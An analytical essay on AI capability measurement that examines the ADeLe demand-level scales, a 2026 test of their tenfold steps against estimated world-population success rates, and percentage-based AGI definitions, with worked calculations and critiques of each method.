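gap = sum, over the nine scales, of (level the occupation needs − level of AI), counting only scales on which the occupation needs more

A receptionist's job might need level 4 in language, level 3 in social interaction and level 3 in problem solving, and no more than AI's published rating on the other six scales. AI is at levels 3, 2 and 2 on the first three, so the gap is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If AI rises one level in language, the gap falls by a third, to 2. If it rises one level in vision, the gap stays at 3, because the job needs no better vision than AI already has.

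A one-level error on one scale could change the order of the more exposed occupations, but it should not change the broad division between them and the less exposed ones. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives a gap of 2.0 for production occupations, 2.5 for food service, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal and teaching occupations, and 6.4 for community and social service. If one point on the index equals one level on one scale, production and sales are less than a level apart. Suppose AI gains a level in social interaction, and that all sales jobs need the higher level while production jobs don't. The gap for sales falls to 1.6, and sales becomes more exposed than production. The gap for teaching could fall only to 4.8, so teaching would still be far from the most exposed group.

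Such an error is quite possible, because the experts found the language rating a close call. Rating language models at level 2 would have widened the gap by one point for every occupation that needs level 3 or above in language, and left it unchanged for the others. A measure that uses the published ratings also compares occupations with the AI of November 2024, although the OECD intends the measure to help people think about the next five to ten years.

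A sum of this kind gives one missing level in language the same weight as one in manipulation, which the OECD's ordinal scales don't justify. Two occupations with the same total can also face different changes. Wealth Professional gives the example of a data entry keyer and a warehouse operative, who may both be highly exposed. Language and reasoning systems would affect the keyer, and robots and machine vision would affect the warehouse operative, so they would need different retraining.

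## ADeLe: rating tasks and systems from 0 to 5+ on 18 dimensions

In ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", Zhou and colleagues rate thousands of test questions by how much of each ability they demand, put the questions to a language model, and calculate its ability levels from its right and wrong answers. The OECD's experts instead chose a level for each ability after studying what AI systems could already do. Zhou and colleagues released their method as a preprint in March 2025, and Nature published the paper in 2026. Other researchers can find the rated questions and offer results for more models on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

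Demands and abilities share a scale, so they can be compared directly. Suppose a system has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure because the system's second ability is two levels too low, and they would explain an actual failure the same way.

### The 18 dimensions

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
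| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
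| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The cognitive dimensions come from an earlier taxonomy of human and machine abilities. Zhou and colleagues dropped the abilities that text can't test, such as auditory processing, and split some of the others. They separated comprehension from expression, for example, because a task can require a lot of understanding but only a one-word answer. They added the knowledge dimensions because general abilities alone wouldn't account for success in scientific subjects.

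The extraneous dimensions cover what makes a question harder without demanding more of any cognitive ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. If a test asks for ten easy additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, a system that gets each one right 95% of the time will get credit only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although ten additions require no more advanced arithmetic than one.

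ADeLe also measures unguessability, the chance that a guess will be wrong (for example, 75% for a question with four options). It isn't one of the 18 dimensions because it describes the question's format and has no corresponding ability.

### Why the levels are where they are

Each of the 18 rubrics describes its dimension and each level, with three sample questions per level. The top class, 5+, covers level 5 and everything above. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to stages of education.

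| Level | Name | Knowledge required | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Everyone |
| 1 | Very low | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Low | Middle school | About 1 in 10 |
| 3 | Intermediate | High school | About 1 in 100 |
| 4 | High | Undergraduate | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Very high | Graduate | About 1 in 10,000, or fewer |

The last column comes from a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a question at level l. Zhou and colleagues based it on statistics for how many people reach each stage of education and on how specialised subjects become at the higher stages, then extended it to all 18 scales. Level 4 in logical reasoning should therefore be about as rare as level 4 in natural science, which gives the scales a common measure that the OECD's lack. Counting the components of an argument would have been another way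 to calibrate logical reasoning, but each dimension would then have had its own unit.

They also state the rule more exactly, in terms of random groups of 10^l people. A question is at level l if at least 95% of such groups contain somebody who answers it correctly and smaller groups don't reach that figure. (The preprint says to take the "highest" such level, but any larger group would also pass, so they must mean the lowest.) If a share p of people can answer, the chance that a group of n includes at least one of them is

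1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of people can answer a question, the chance that at least one person in a group can answer it is 63% for a group of 100 and over 99.9% for a group of 1,000. The question is therefore at level 3. By the same formula, level 3 covers questions that about 0.3% to 3% of people can answer.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that a model's ability level doesn't depend on which other AI systems are tested. This is an advantage over statistical methods that estimate each system's ability from the results of a whole pool of systems, because a new generation of models can change every system's score. But the rule of thumb refers to a population of people, so the levels are partly norm-referenced even though the rubrics are worded as criteria.

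Raters assign levels by applying descriptions, without counting how many people can do each task, so a description may not match the rule about how many people succeed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known test of understanding false beliefs may be level 4 for mind modelling, which would mean that about one person in a thousand could pass it. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most children can answer correctly by about age five. The example for logical reasoning, which may also be level 4, asks how A relates to E if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The answer is that nothing follows, and surely more than one adult in a thousand could work that out. In both cases the level seems to reflect how sophisticated the reasoning is, not how few people can do it.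 Human test results are therefore needed to show whether the steps between levels are equally large.

### Rating 16,108 questions

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A benchmark qualified only if GPT-4-level models scored below 75% on it, its questions had objective answers that a program could check, and its multiple-choice questions had at least four options. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions. They removed those that an AI reviewer rated as probably wrong, subjective or ambiguous, and those for which two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. After a few technical exclusions, 16,108 questions remained.

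GPT-4o rated every question on every dimension, for a total of 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. For example, it rated a medical question about a 58-year-old man 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for mind modelling.

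These ratings are useful even before anyone tests a model because they show what a benchmark demands. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also demand a good deal on nearly every other dimension, so a low score might have many causes. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time contain only questions that demand about the same level of it, so they can't show the level at which a model starts to fail.

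The ADeLe Team, writing after the Nature publication, compared what 14 of the benchmarks measure with what their designers claim they measure. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, scored 33%, which appears to mean that the claimed and measured dimensions total six, with two in both groups. Nine of the 14 scored 0%. These scores depend on how the team interpreted the designers' claims as well as on GPT-4o's ratings.

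### From answers to an ability level

To measure a model's ability on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues exclude every question that demands more of some other dimension. A question about a population, for instance, demands level 2 of identifying relevant information and at most level 1 of anything else, so it counts towards that ability. The medical question also demands level 2 of identifying relevant information, but they exclude it because a model that answered wrongly might have lacked the medical knowledge instead.

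They then plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a characteristic curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as demand rises. The curve has the logistic form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand level, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the demand at which the chance is exactly 50%. They take a as the model's ability level. When d equals a, the exponent is 0, so the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half.

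Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If k were 1, it would succeed on 91% of questions at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. An ability of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean the model can be trusted with everything up to level 4. The 50% mark is a convention from psychological testing, and someone who needed success 80% of the time would read a lower number off the same curve. The convention is explicit, though, unlike the OECD's standard of reliability.

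The same model's results show how an ability differs from an average. After the filtering, 3,785 questions remain for natural science, and Llama gets 62% of them right. Suppose the test included 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5. They would make up 99% of the test, so the average would fall almost to the model's success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. Anyone who saw only the averages might think the model had become much worse.

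The ability stays at 4.3 because the model's success rate at each level is unchanged. The fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions, and less weight to levels with fewer. This stability matters because test designers often add harder questions when models start to score well.

Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve to the right of level 0. This area is nearly equal to the 50% point for a model that almost always succeeds on the easiest questions, but the two differ for very weak models. For example, if a model's curve has k = 0.5 and falls from 44% at level 0, its ability is about 1.15, but it succeeds only about 30% of the time at that demand. An advantage of using the area is that ability can't be negative.

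### Agreement between the raters

The method depends on whether different raters give the same question the same level. Five of the paper's authors tested this on 900 questions, 50 for each dimension, with three people rating each question independently. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

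On a scale from 0 to 5, random ratings have a variance of 2.92. If three people rate a question 3, 3 and 4, the variance is 0.33 and the agreement index is 0.89. If they rate it 2, 3 and 4, the index is 0.66. Researchers usually consider an index above 0.7 good.

Agreement among the five raters averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for several other dimensions. Their ratings were usually within about one level of one another. This is respectable for such a difficult judgement, but under the rule of thumb one level is a tenfold difference in how many people could answer. Random rating is also an easy baseline to beat, and raters who had helped to write the paper probably understood the rubrics better than outsiders would. The raters attributed their disagreements to unfamiliar words, gaps in their own knowledge, cultural differences and, in a few cases,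 tiredness.

The human raters then met to discuss the questions on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues describe these figures as correlations in one place and as r_WG in another. The difference matters because a rater who scored every question exactly one level too high would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

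Using an AI model as the rater made the project feasible, since a person needed 30 minutes to an hour to rate 50 questions on one dimension. It also makes the ratings easier to reproduce. But GPT-4o got only 71% of the 16,108 questions right, so it often had to judge the demands of questions it couldn't answer. The human raters also struggled with questions outside their expertise.

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to grade the answers and was one of the models tested. It was also the model whose successes were easiest to predict. Its role as rater probably isn't the main reason, because methods that didn't use its ratings also predicted its successes better than any other model's. A likelier cause is that Zhou and colleagues had removed the questions on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade.

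### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues profiled six models from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% of the questions right, and the strongest, o1, got 84%. The profiles are more informative than these averages because different kinds of progress show up on different dimensions.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models such as o1 were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling. Even a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed these gains after its developers trained it on the output of a much larger reasoning model, a process called distillation. But small distilled models were weak at spatial reasoning, which may need size as well as step-by-step work.

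The result for mind modelling is tentative because only about 340 questions counted towards it, 13 of them at level 5. The questions were also text questions with fixed answers, so they don't measure how well a model handles a real conversation.

Llama-3.1-405B has more than four times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-90B, but its abilities were only slightly higher on most dimensions. The larger model also belongs to an earlier release, so size wasn't the only difference between them. Zhou and colleagues found similar diminishing returns between the two largest DeepSeek models, which came from the same release. They argue that abilities are more reliable evidence of diminishing returns than average scores, which have to level off as they approach 100%.

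### Predicting success on new questions

An explanation of past failures should also help predict new ones. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program, called an assessor, to estimate the chance that the model would answer a given question correctly. The assessor used only the question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two methods that used the question's text. One averaged the words' embeddings, which are numerical representations of them, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama retrained to make the same estimate.

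The table gives two measures of how well each method worked, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second, in brackets, is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

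| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels distinguished successes from failures only as well as the retrained Llama did, but their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training an assessor on the demand levels took about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while training Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ADeLe Team later published almost identical figures for the first two rows.

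The averages are less impressive for o1, the strongest model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions of its results scored nearly the same whether they came from the demand levels (0.710) or the retrained Llama (0.704). The demand levels still gave much better probabilities, with an average gap of 0.015 against Llama's 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since a predictor can learn little from a model that seldom fails.

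They also tested which dimensions were needed to predict success. An assessor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, so much of the models' success was predictable without any of the cognitive or knowledge dimensions. It scored only 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. On those benchmarks, an assessor using six selected measures, including logical reasoning and unguessability, scored 0.742, compared with 0.747 for all 19. Most of the 18 dimensions therefore add very little to the predictions, although they may still help to explain a particular failure.

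The assessors in the table made their predictions without using ability levels, although the ADeLe Team describes prediction as matching a model's ability profile with a question's demands. Each assessor was trained directly on the questions' demands and the model's results. Their success is good evidence that the demand levels capture something real about difficulty, but weaker evidence for the ability levels, which depend on further choices about filtering and fitting.

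*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly uses a prompt's demand levels to predict, before the model answers, how likely the answer is to be wrong. Someone could use this prediction to send a hard question to a stronger model or a person.

### Questions that demand several abilities at once

Zhou and colleagues keep a question for a dimension if no other dimension demands a higher level, so tied dimensions share the question. For example, a question at level 4 in both logical reasoning and abstraction, and no higher in any other dimension, counts towards both abilities. Such ties are common. The question counts that the ADeLe Team prints beside its 18 sets of curves add up to about 50,600, but there are only 16,108 questions, so the average question counts towards about three abilities.

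This can lower a model's score for an ability it doesn't lack. Suppose 100 questions count towards abstraction at level 4, and 80 of them also demand level 4 in logical reasoning. A model that can do the abstraction but not the logic succeeds on 20%, so its abstraction score comes out well below 4. If only 30 of the 100 had demanded that much logic, the same model would have succeeded on 70%, and its score would probably be above 4.

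So an ability level is stable when more questions of the same kind are added, as in the Llama example, but it can change when the mixture of demands changes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering makes the results depend on how the dimensions correlate in their set of questions. Most of the correlations are low or moderate. The two above 0.8 both involve abstraction, so abstraction is the dimension most exposed to this problem.

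They point out that even with a correlation of 0.8, some questions can be high on one dimension and zero on the other. Adding more of these questions would be the obvious remedy, but existing benchmarks contain few of them. Zhou and colleagues also made a shorter version of the test by removing most of the questions whose demands closely resembled those of others. Its 6,179 questions give nearly the same profiles, which is somewhat reassuring. However, its overall distribution of demands is also similar to the full test's, so it doesn't show how a very different mixture would affect the profiles.

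The questions are also limited to text and to short answers that a program can check. Few of them demand much verbal expression, spatial reasoning or mind modelling, and hardly any require a model to act, see what happens and adapt. The profiles therefore provide little information about robots, or about agents that use software tools to work through long tasks.

### The open top class

Level 5+ has no upper limit, so it groups questions that one person in 10,000 can answer with questions that nobody can. This weakens the claim that adding harder questions leaves a system's measured ability unchanged. Adding copies of existing level 5 questions does leave it unchanged, but if someone added questions that a longer scale would place at level 7, GPT-4o would have to label them 5+ as well. The tested system's success rate at 5+ would then fall, lowering its ability level.

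An ability score can exceed 5 if a model succeeds on more than half of the hardest questions. There are then no data near the 50% point, so the score depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the last level. To ensure that every curve eventually falls, Zhou and colleagues add an invented result of zero success at level 20 to each fit and give it half of the total weight.

For Llama in natural science, the invented result should make little difference, because the curve has already fallen below 50% by level 5. It matters much more for a model that still succeeds on 80% of the questions at 5+. If that model's curve drops from there to 2% at level 20, it crosses 50% at about 8.9. If Zhou and colleagues had put the invented result at level 15 and the curve reached 2% there, it would cross at about 7.6. The model's ability score would be more than a level lower, based on the same answers.

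Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, that raters would apply only to questions already rated 5+. Ratings below 5 would not change. The second rubric would help only if the test also gained many more very hard questions, because some dimensions have fewer than 20 questions at the top level.

In an account written after the Nature publication, the ADeLe Team still shows the original 15 models and acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The strongest of the 15, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly at "low" reasoning effort. A 2026 model that did much better on the same questions would have abilities above 5 on many dimensions, and the exact figures would depend largely on the invented result at level 20.

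## Are the steps of a 0-to-5 scale equal? A test against the world population

Zhou and colleagues intended success to become ten times rarer among people with each ADeLe level, which would make the steps equal. However, they never counted how many people could answer the questions. In February 2026, Romero and colleagues tried to estimate those numbers and found that a factor of ten doesn't fit every ability.

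### From a share of people to a level

Suppose success becomes B times rarer with each level. B is called the base, and ADeLe assumes it is 10. The share of the world population that succeeds at level L, written p, is then a starting value divided by B^L. Romero and colleagues use the square root of B as the starting value:

p = √B ÷ B^L

Rearranging gives B^L = √B ÷ p, and taking logarithms to base B gives the level:

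L = log_B(√B ÷ p)

For example, if B is 10 and 1% of people can answer a question, √B ÷ p is 3.16 ÷ 0.01, or 316, and L is 2.5. The square root makes the formula nearly match the ADeLe rule about random groups. For 95% of groups of 10^L people to include someone who succeeds, p has to be about 3 ÷ 10^L, and the formula gives 3.16 ÷ 10^L when B is 10.

The paper's formula doesn't match its written description, which places questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer between levels 0 and 1. With a base of 10, the formula gives a level of 0.5 when 100% of people can answer a question and 1.5 when 10% can. A question would be at level 0 only if 316% of the population could answer it. The formula also gives levels half a level lower than the ADeLe rule of thumb. A question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 3 under that rule but 2.5 under the formula.

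A constant shift of half a level doesn't affect the test, because the test measures only the size of the steps. The shift does weaken the claim that these are ratio scales, because level 0 in this formula corresponds to an impossible share of people and so can't be a true zero. Even with perfect tenfold steps, the levels would form only an interval scale, like degrees Celsius.

### Estimating how the whole world would do

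Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues started with tests that narrower groups had taken and kept the questions that don't need pictures.

| Test | Main group tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, an international mathematics and science study | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
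| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Nearly 97,000 people with an average age of 26, about 75% of them in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 middle-aged and older adults in the UK | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of language models | 189 people in the US and UK | 401 |

Romero and colleagues then asked five language models to estimate how everyone else would do. For example, one PISA question has pupils calculate a man's walking speed from a given formula linking the length of his steps to the number he takes per minute. Nineteen percent of the pupils who took it got it right. The researchers gave the models this figure and a description of the pupils, then asked for the probability that a random person anywhere in the world in 2025 would succeed, allowing for schooling, forgetting, health and cognitive decline. They worded each prompt in 27 ways to check that the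 phrasing didn't matter much.

"Anywhere in the world" includes babies, as they acknowledge, so no written question could have a success rate of 100%. They also note that AI may reach a "human level" based on everyone more easily than one based on healthy, educated adults. This matters less for the size of the steps, because if a fixed share of people can't read any of the questions, every success rate falls by the same proportion and all the levels shift together.

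### How good the estimates are

Romero and colleagues couldn't check the world estimates directly, so they tested the method on cases where they knew the answer. They gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who had taken the test. The natural baseline is to assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

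| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, five language models | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Average error, no adjustment | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with true rates, five language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with true rates, no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 means the estimate was wrong by three percentage points on average. The models clearly helped on ICAR, where they cut the error by roughly a third to a half. On TIMSS, two of them beat the unadjusted figure by less than one percentage point and the other three did worse. All five were worse at ordering the questions by difficulty. The comparison is rough because the averages may not cover exactly the same groups and questions, but it gives little reason to think the adjustment helped on TIMSS.

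TIMSS is the more relevant case, because an estimate for the world has to cover different countries and school systems. Romero and colleagues found that the estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They argue that the method gets predictably worse with cultural distance. Even if so, most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so the method is weakest for most of the population it is supposed to describe.

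The language models also disagreed about the world population. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. The paper calls these differences errors, but nobody knows the true world rates, so they only measure how far each model's estimates were from the pupils' results. If the models judged the same questions, DeepSeek's estimates must have been at least 34 points away from each of the other models' on average, so DeepSeek and the others cannot both be close to correct.

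In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used data that Romero had shared but not the world estimates, because it considered extrapolation to all of humanity "too fragile for now". There is also no settled way to judge such estimates. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, found that researchers had been using one-off tasks and measures to test how well language models simulate people, so their results could not be compared.

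### The fitted bases

To find the base for an ability, Romero and colleagues kept only the questions that required at least as much of that ability as of any other. They used the formula with a base of 10 to convert each question's estimated world success rate into a level, averaged these levels across questions with the same ADeLe rating, and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the ADeLe rule is right, the line should rise by one calculated level for each ADeLe level. For knowledge it rises by only 0.71, so each step makes success about 5.1 times rarer (10^0.71).

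The last two columns of this table are calculated from the fitted lines. The first of them shows how much rarer success becomes between levels 1 and 5, and the second shows how many people could answer a question at level 3.

| Ability | Base | Four steps | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1.05 million | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 83,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000 | 1 in 310 |
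| Knowledge | 5.1 | 677 | 1 in 270 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | 105 | 1 in 19 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 81 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 8 | 1 in 15 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7 | 1 in 13 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 3 | 1 in 56 |

With tenfold steps, four steps would always mean a factor of 10,000. Romero and colleagues describe the knowledge and metacognition scales as well calibrated and see no need to change their bases. That seems generous for knowledge, where the factor is about a fifteenth of the intended 10,000. They suggest moving some Volume and Attention levels up, moving some comprehension and spatial levels down, and finding harder questions for levels 4 and 5 of the comprehension and spatial scales.

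If these figures are right, comparing levels across abilities is unsafe. For example, a system at level 4 in comprehension and level 3 in knowledge would be stronger in knowledge relative to people, despite the lower level. On the fitted lines, about 1 person in 21 can answer a level 4 comprehension question, but only 1 in 270 can answer a level 3 knowledge question.

Steps that are unequal when measured by how many people succeed may be equal by another measure. ADeLe defines Volume by the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and above the lowest levels each step means about ten times as long, so these steps are about equal on a logarithmic time scale. It isn't surprising that more than nine-tenths of the people who could do a task would fail at one that takes ten times as long. The Volume scale probably needs no adjustment for someone who wants to know how long a job an AI system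 can handle.

### How much weight the bases can bear

Each line runs through at most five points, one per level. Romero and colleagues averaged within levels so that the many easy questions wouldn't outweigh the few hard ones. The drawback is that a level with a handful of questions influences the line as much as a level with hundreds.

The paper reports how closely the points follow each line, which allows a rough calculation of the uncertainty. Assuming that every fit used all five levels, the usual 95% interval runs from below 1 to above 3,000 for the Volume base and from about 1 to 26 for the knowledge base, so neither rules out a base of 10. The intervals for comprehension and spatial reasoning have upper limits of about 4 and 2, so the evidence against tenfold steps comes mainly from the abilities with low bases. These intervals reflect only the scatter of the points and ignore any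 errors in the world estimates.

The low bases may have causes other than the rubrics. One possibility is guessing, since many of the questions are multiple-choice. Suppose 30% of people know the answer to a level 1 question and 0.3% know the answer to a level 3 question, as the tenfold rule requires. With four options, a quarter of the others guess correctly, so 47.5% succeed at level 1 and 25.2% at level 3. Unless the estimates are corrected for guessing, a true base of 10 would be estimated as 1.4.

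The line may also be too flat because test designers choose questions that a reasonable number of test-takers can answer. A question that only one person in 10,000 can answer is useless in a school examination, so the questions rated level 4 in these tests may be unusually easy for that level.

Errors in the world estimates can raise or lower a base, but only if they vary with difficulty. If the language models' estimates are half the true share at every level, the base stays the same. If they are half the true share at level 1 and an eighth of it at level 4, they overstate the fall in share over those three steps by a factor of 4, and a true base of 10 is estimated as 16.

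Some of the fitted lines are hard to believe. The line for spatial reasoning implies that only about 3% of people could answer a question at level 1, although such a question demands very little of any ability. The line for mind modelling slopes downwards, which implies that people find more demanding questions easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples at levels 3 and 4. They are surely right, but the same shortage may have affected other abilities less visibly.

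I wouldn't replace the tens in ADeLe with these numbers. Nobody has yet established equal steps, and the first attempt to check them found large differences between abilities. Until someone does better, an ADeLe profile is more dependable for comparing two systems on the same ability than for finding one system's strongest ability.

### What testing real people would settle

Checking the lower levels wouldn't be very expensive. Suppose again that 30% of people can answer a level 1 question. At level 3 the share should be 0.3% if the base is 10, and about 1.2% if it is 5.1. In a random sample of 3,000 people, about 9 would answer correctly in the first case and about 35 in the second. A few dozen open-ended questions per ability, translated carefully and given to samples of this size in many countries, would show whether the steps from 1 to 3 are equal without relying on a language model to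 estimate how people would answer.

The existing data can't support this test. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which tries to place human performance on a different scale of AI capability, reports that researchers collect human results inconsistently across difficulty levels. It calls for standard baselines that cover both easy and hard questions.

Real test results can place one group of people on the scales. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses 183 TIMSS questions for pupils aged 13 to 14 to define a hypothetical pupil, who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails the rest. This represents someone at about the top fifth of the class, although real pupils' mistakes don't follow question difficulty so strictly. On every ability that allowed a comparison, language models overtook this pupil between mid-2023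 and mid-2024. That result doesn't depend on estimating how the world population would perform, but it can't show whether the steps above or below the pupil are equal.

The upper levels are much harder to test. With tenfold steps from the same starting point, about 1 person in 33,000 could answer a question at level 5, so a random sample would need about 330,000 people to produce ten correct answers. Researchers could test far fewer people if they sampled specialists separately and weighted the results by the number of such specialists, provided that hardly anyone else could answer.

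If a scale has enough levels, there are too few people to define the highest ones. Zhou and colleagues propose longer scales, and their rule of thumb implies that one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today, could answer a question at level 10. At level 11, the expected number is less than one.

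## Percentage scores and profiles in place of levels

Two recent designs for measuring AGI avoid the problem of unequal steps between levels by having no levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. It scores each system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, gives a system ten percentiles and no total. Both designs still contain cut-offs, but these are harder to see than the boundaries of a six-level scale.

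### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people with large vocabularies usually know many facts too, but they may not be especially quick to press a button when a light comes on, so vocabulary and factual knowledge belong to one group and reaction time to another. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, at the bottom.

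Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
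| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding false statements | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
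| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed these two totals in August 2026. They describe that year's models poorly, but they show how the method works.

The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and they needn't vary in the same way among machines. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which would be a very strange result for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this point. They use the theory to choose which abilities to test, but not to weight them. They give on-the-spot reasoning the same ten points as every other domain because they don't assume that it predicts an AI's results on other cognitive tests as strongly as it predicts a person's.

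### What earns a point

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities, most of which have a pass mark. For example, a system earns four points for avoiding false statements if it makes them on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A system that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would gain nothing, while a further cut to 4% would gain it four points, more than GPT-5 earned in the whole Speed domain.

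Visual perception is also worth four points. A system earns two of them for being proficient at one of five tasks, such as captioning images, and all four for being proficient at all five. A system proficient at four tasks therefore gets the same two points as one proficient at a single task.

The test of induction also uses percentile cut-offs. It consists of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The verbal and visual versions are worth two points each. A system gets nothing below the 50th percentile of a human population, one point from the 50th to just below the 90th, and two points from the 90th upwards. These are the cut-offs for Levels 2 and 3 on Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no more reason for them than Morris and colleagues did. The AGI score is in effect a scale with 101 levels, built from many smaller pass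 marks.

The pass marks don't all refer to the same people, either. For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. For physics, it needs the top grade on two American school examinations, which is often at or above the 80th percentile of the students who take them. Other marks, such as 80% on five tests of visual reasoning, don't refer to any group. Aguilera Briones's high rating for the precision of this definition's human comparison therefore seems generous.

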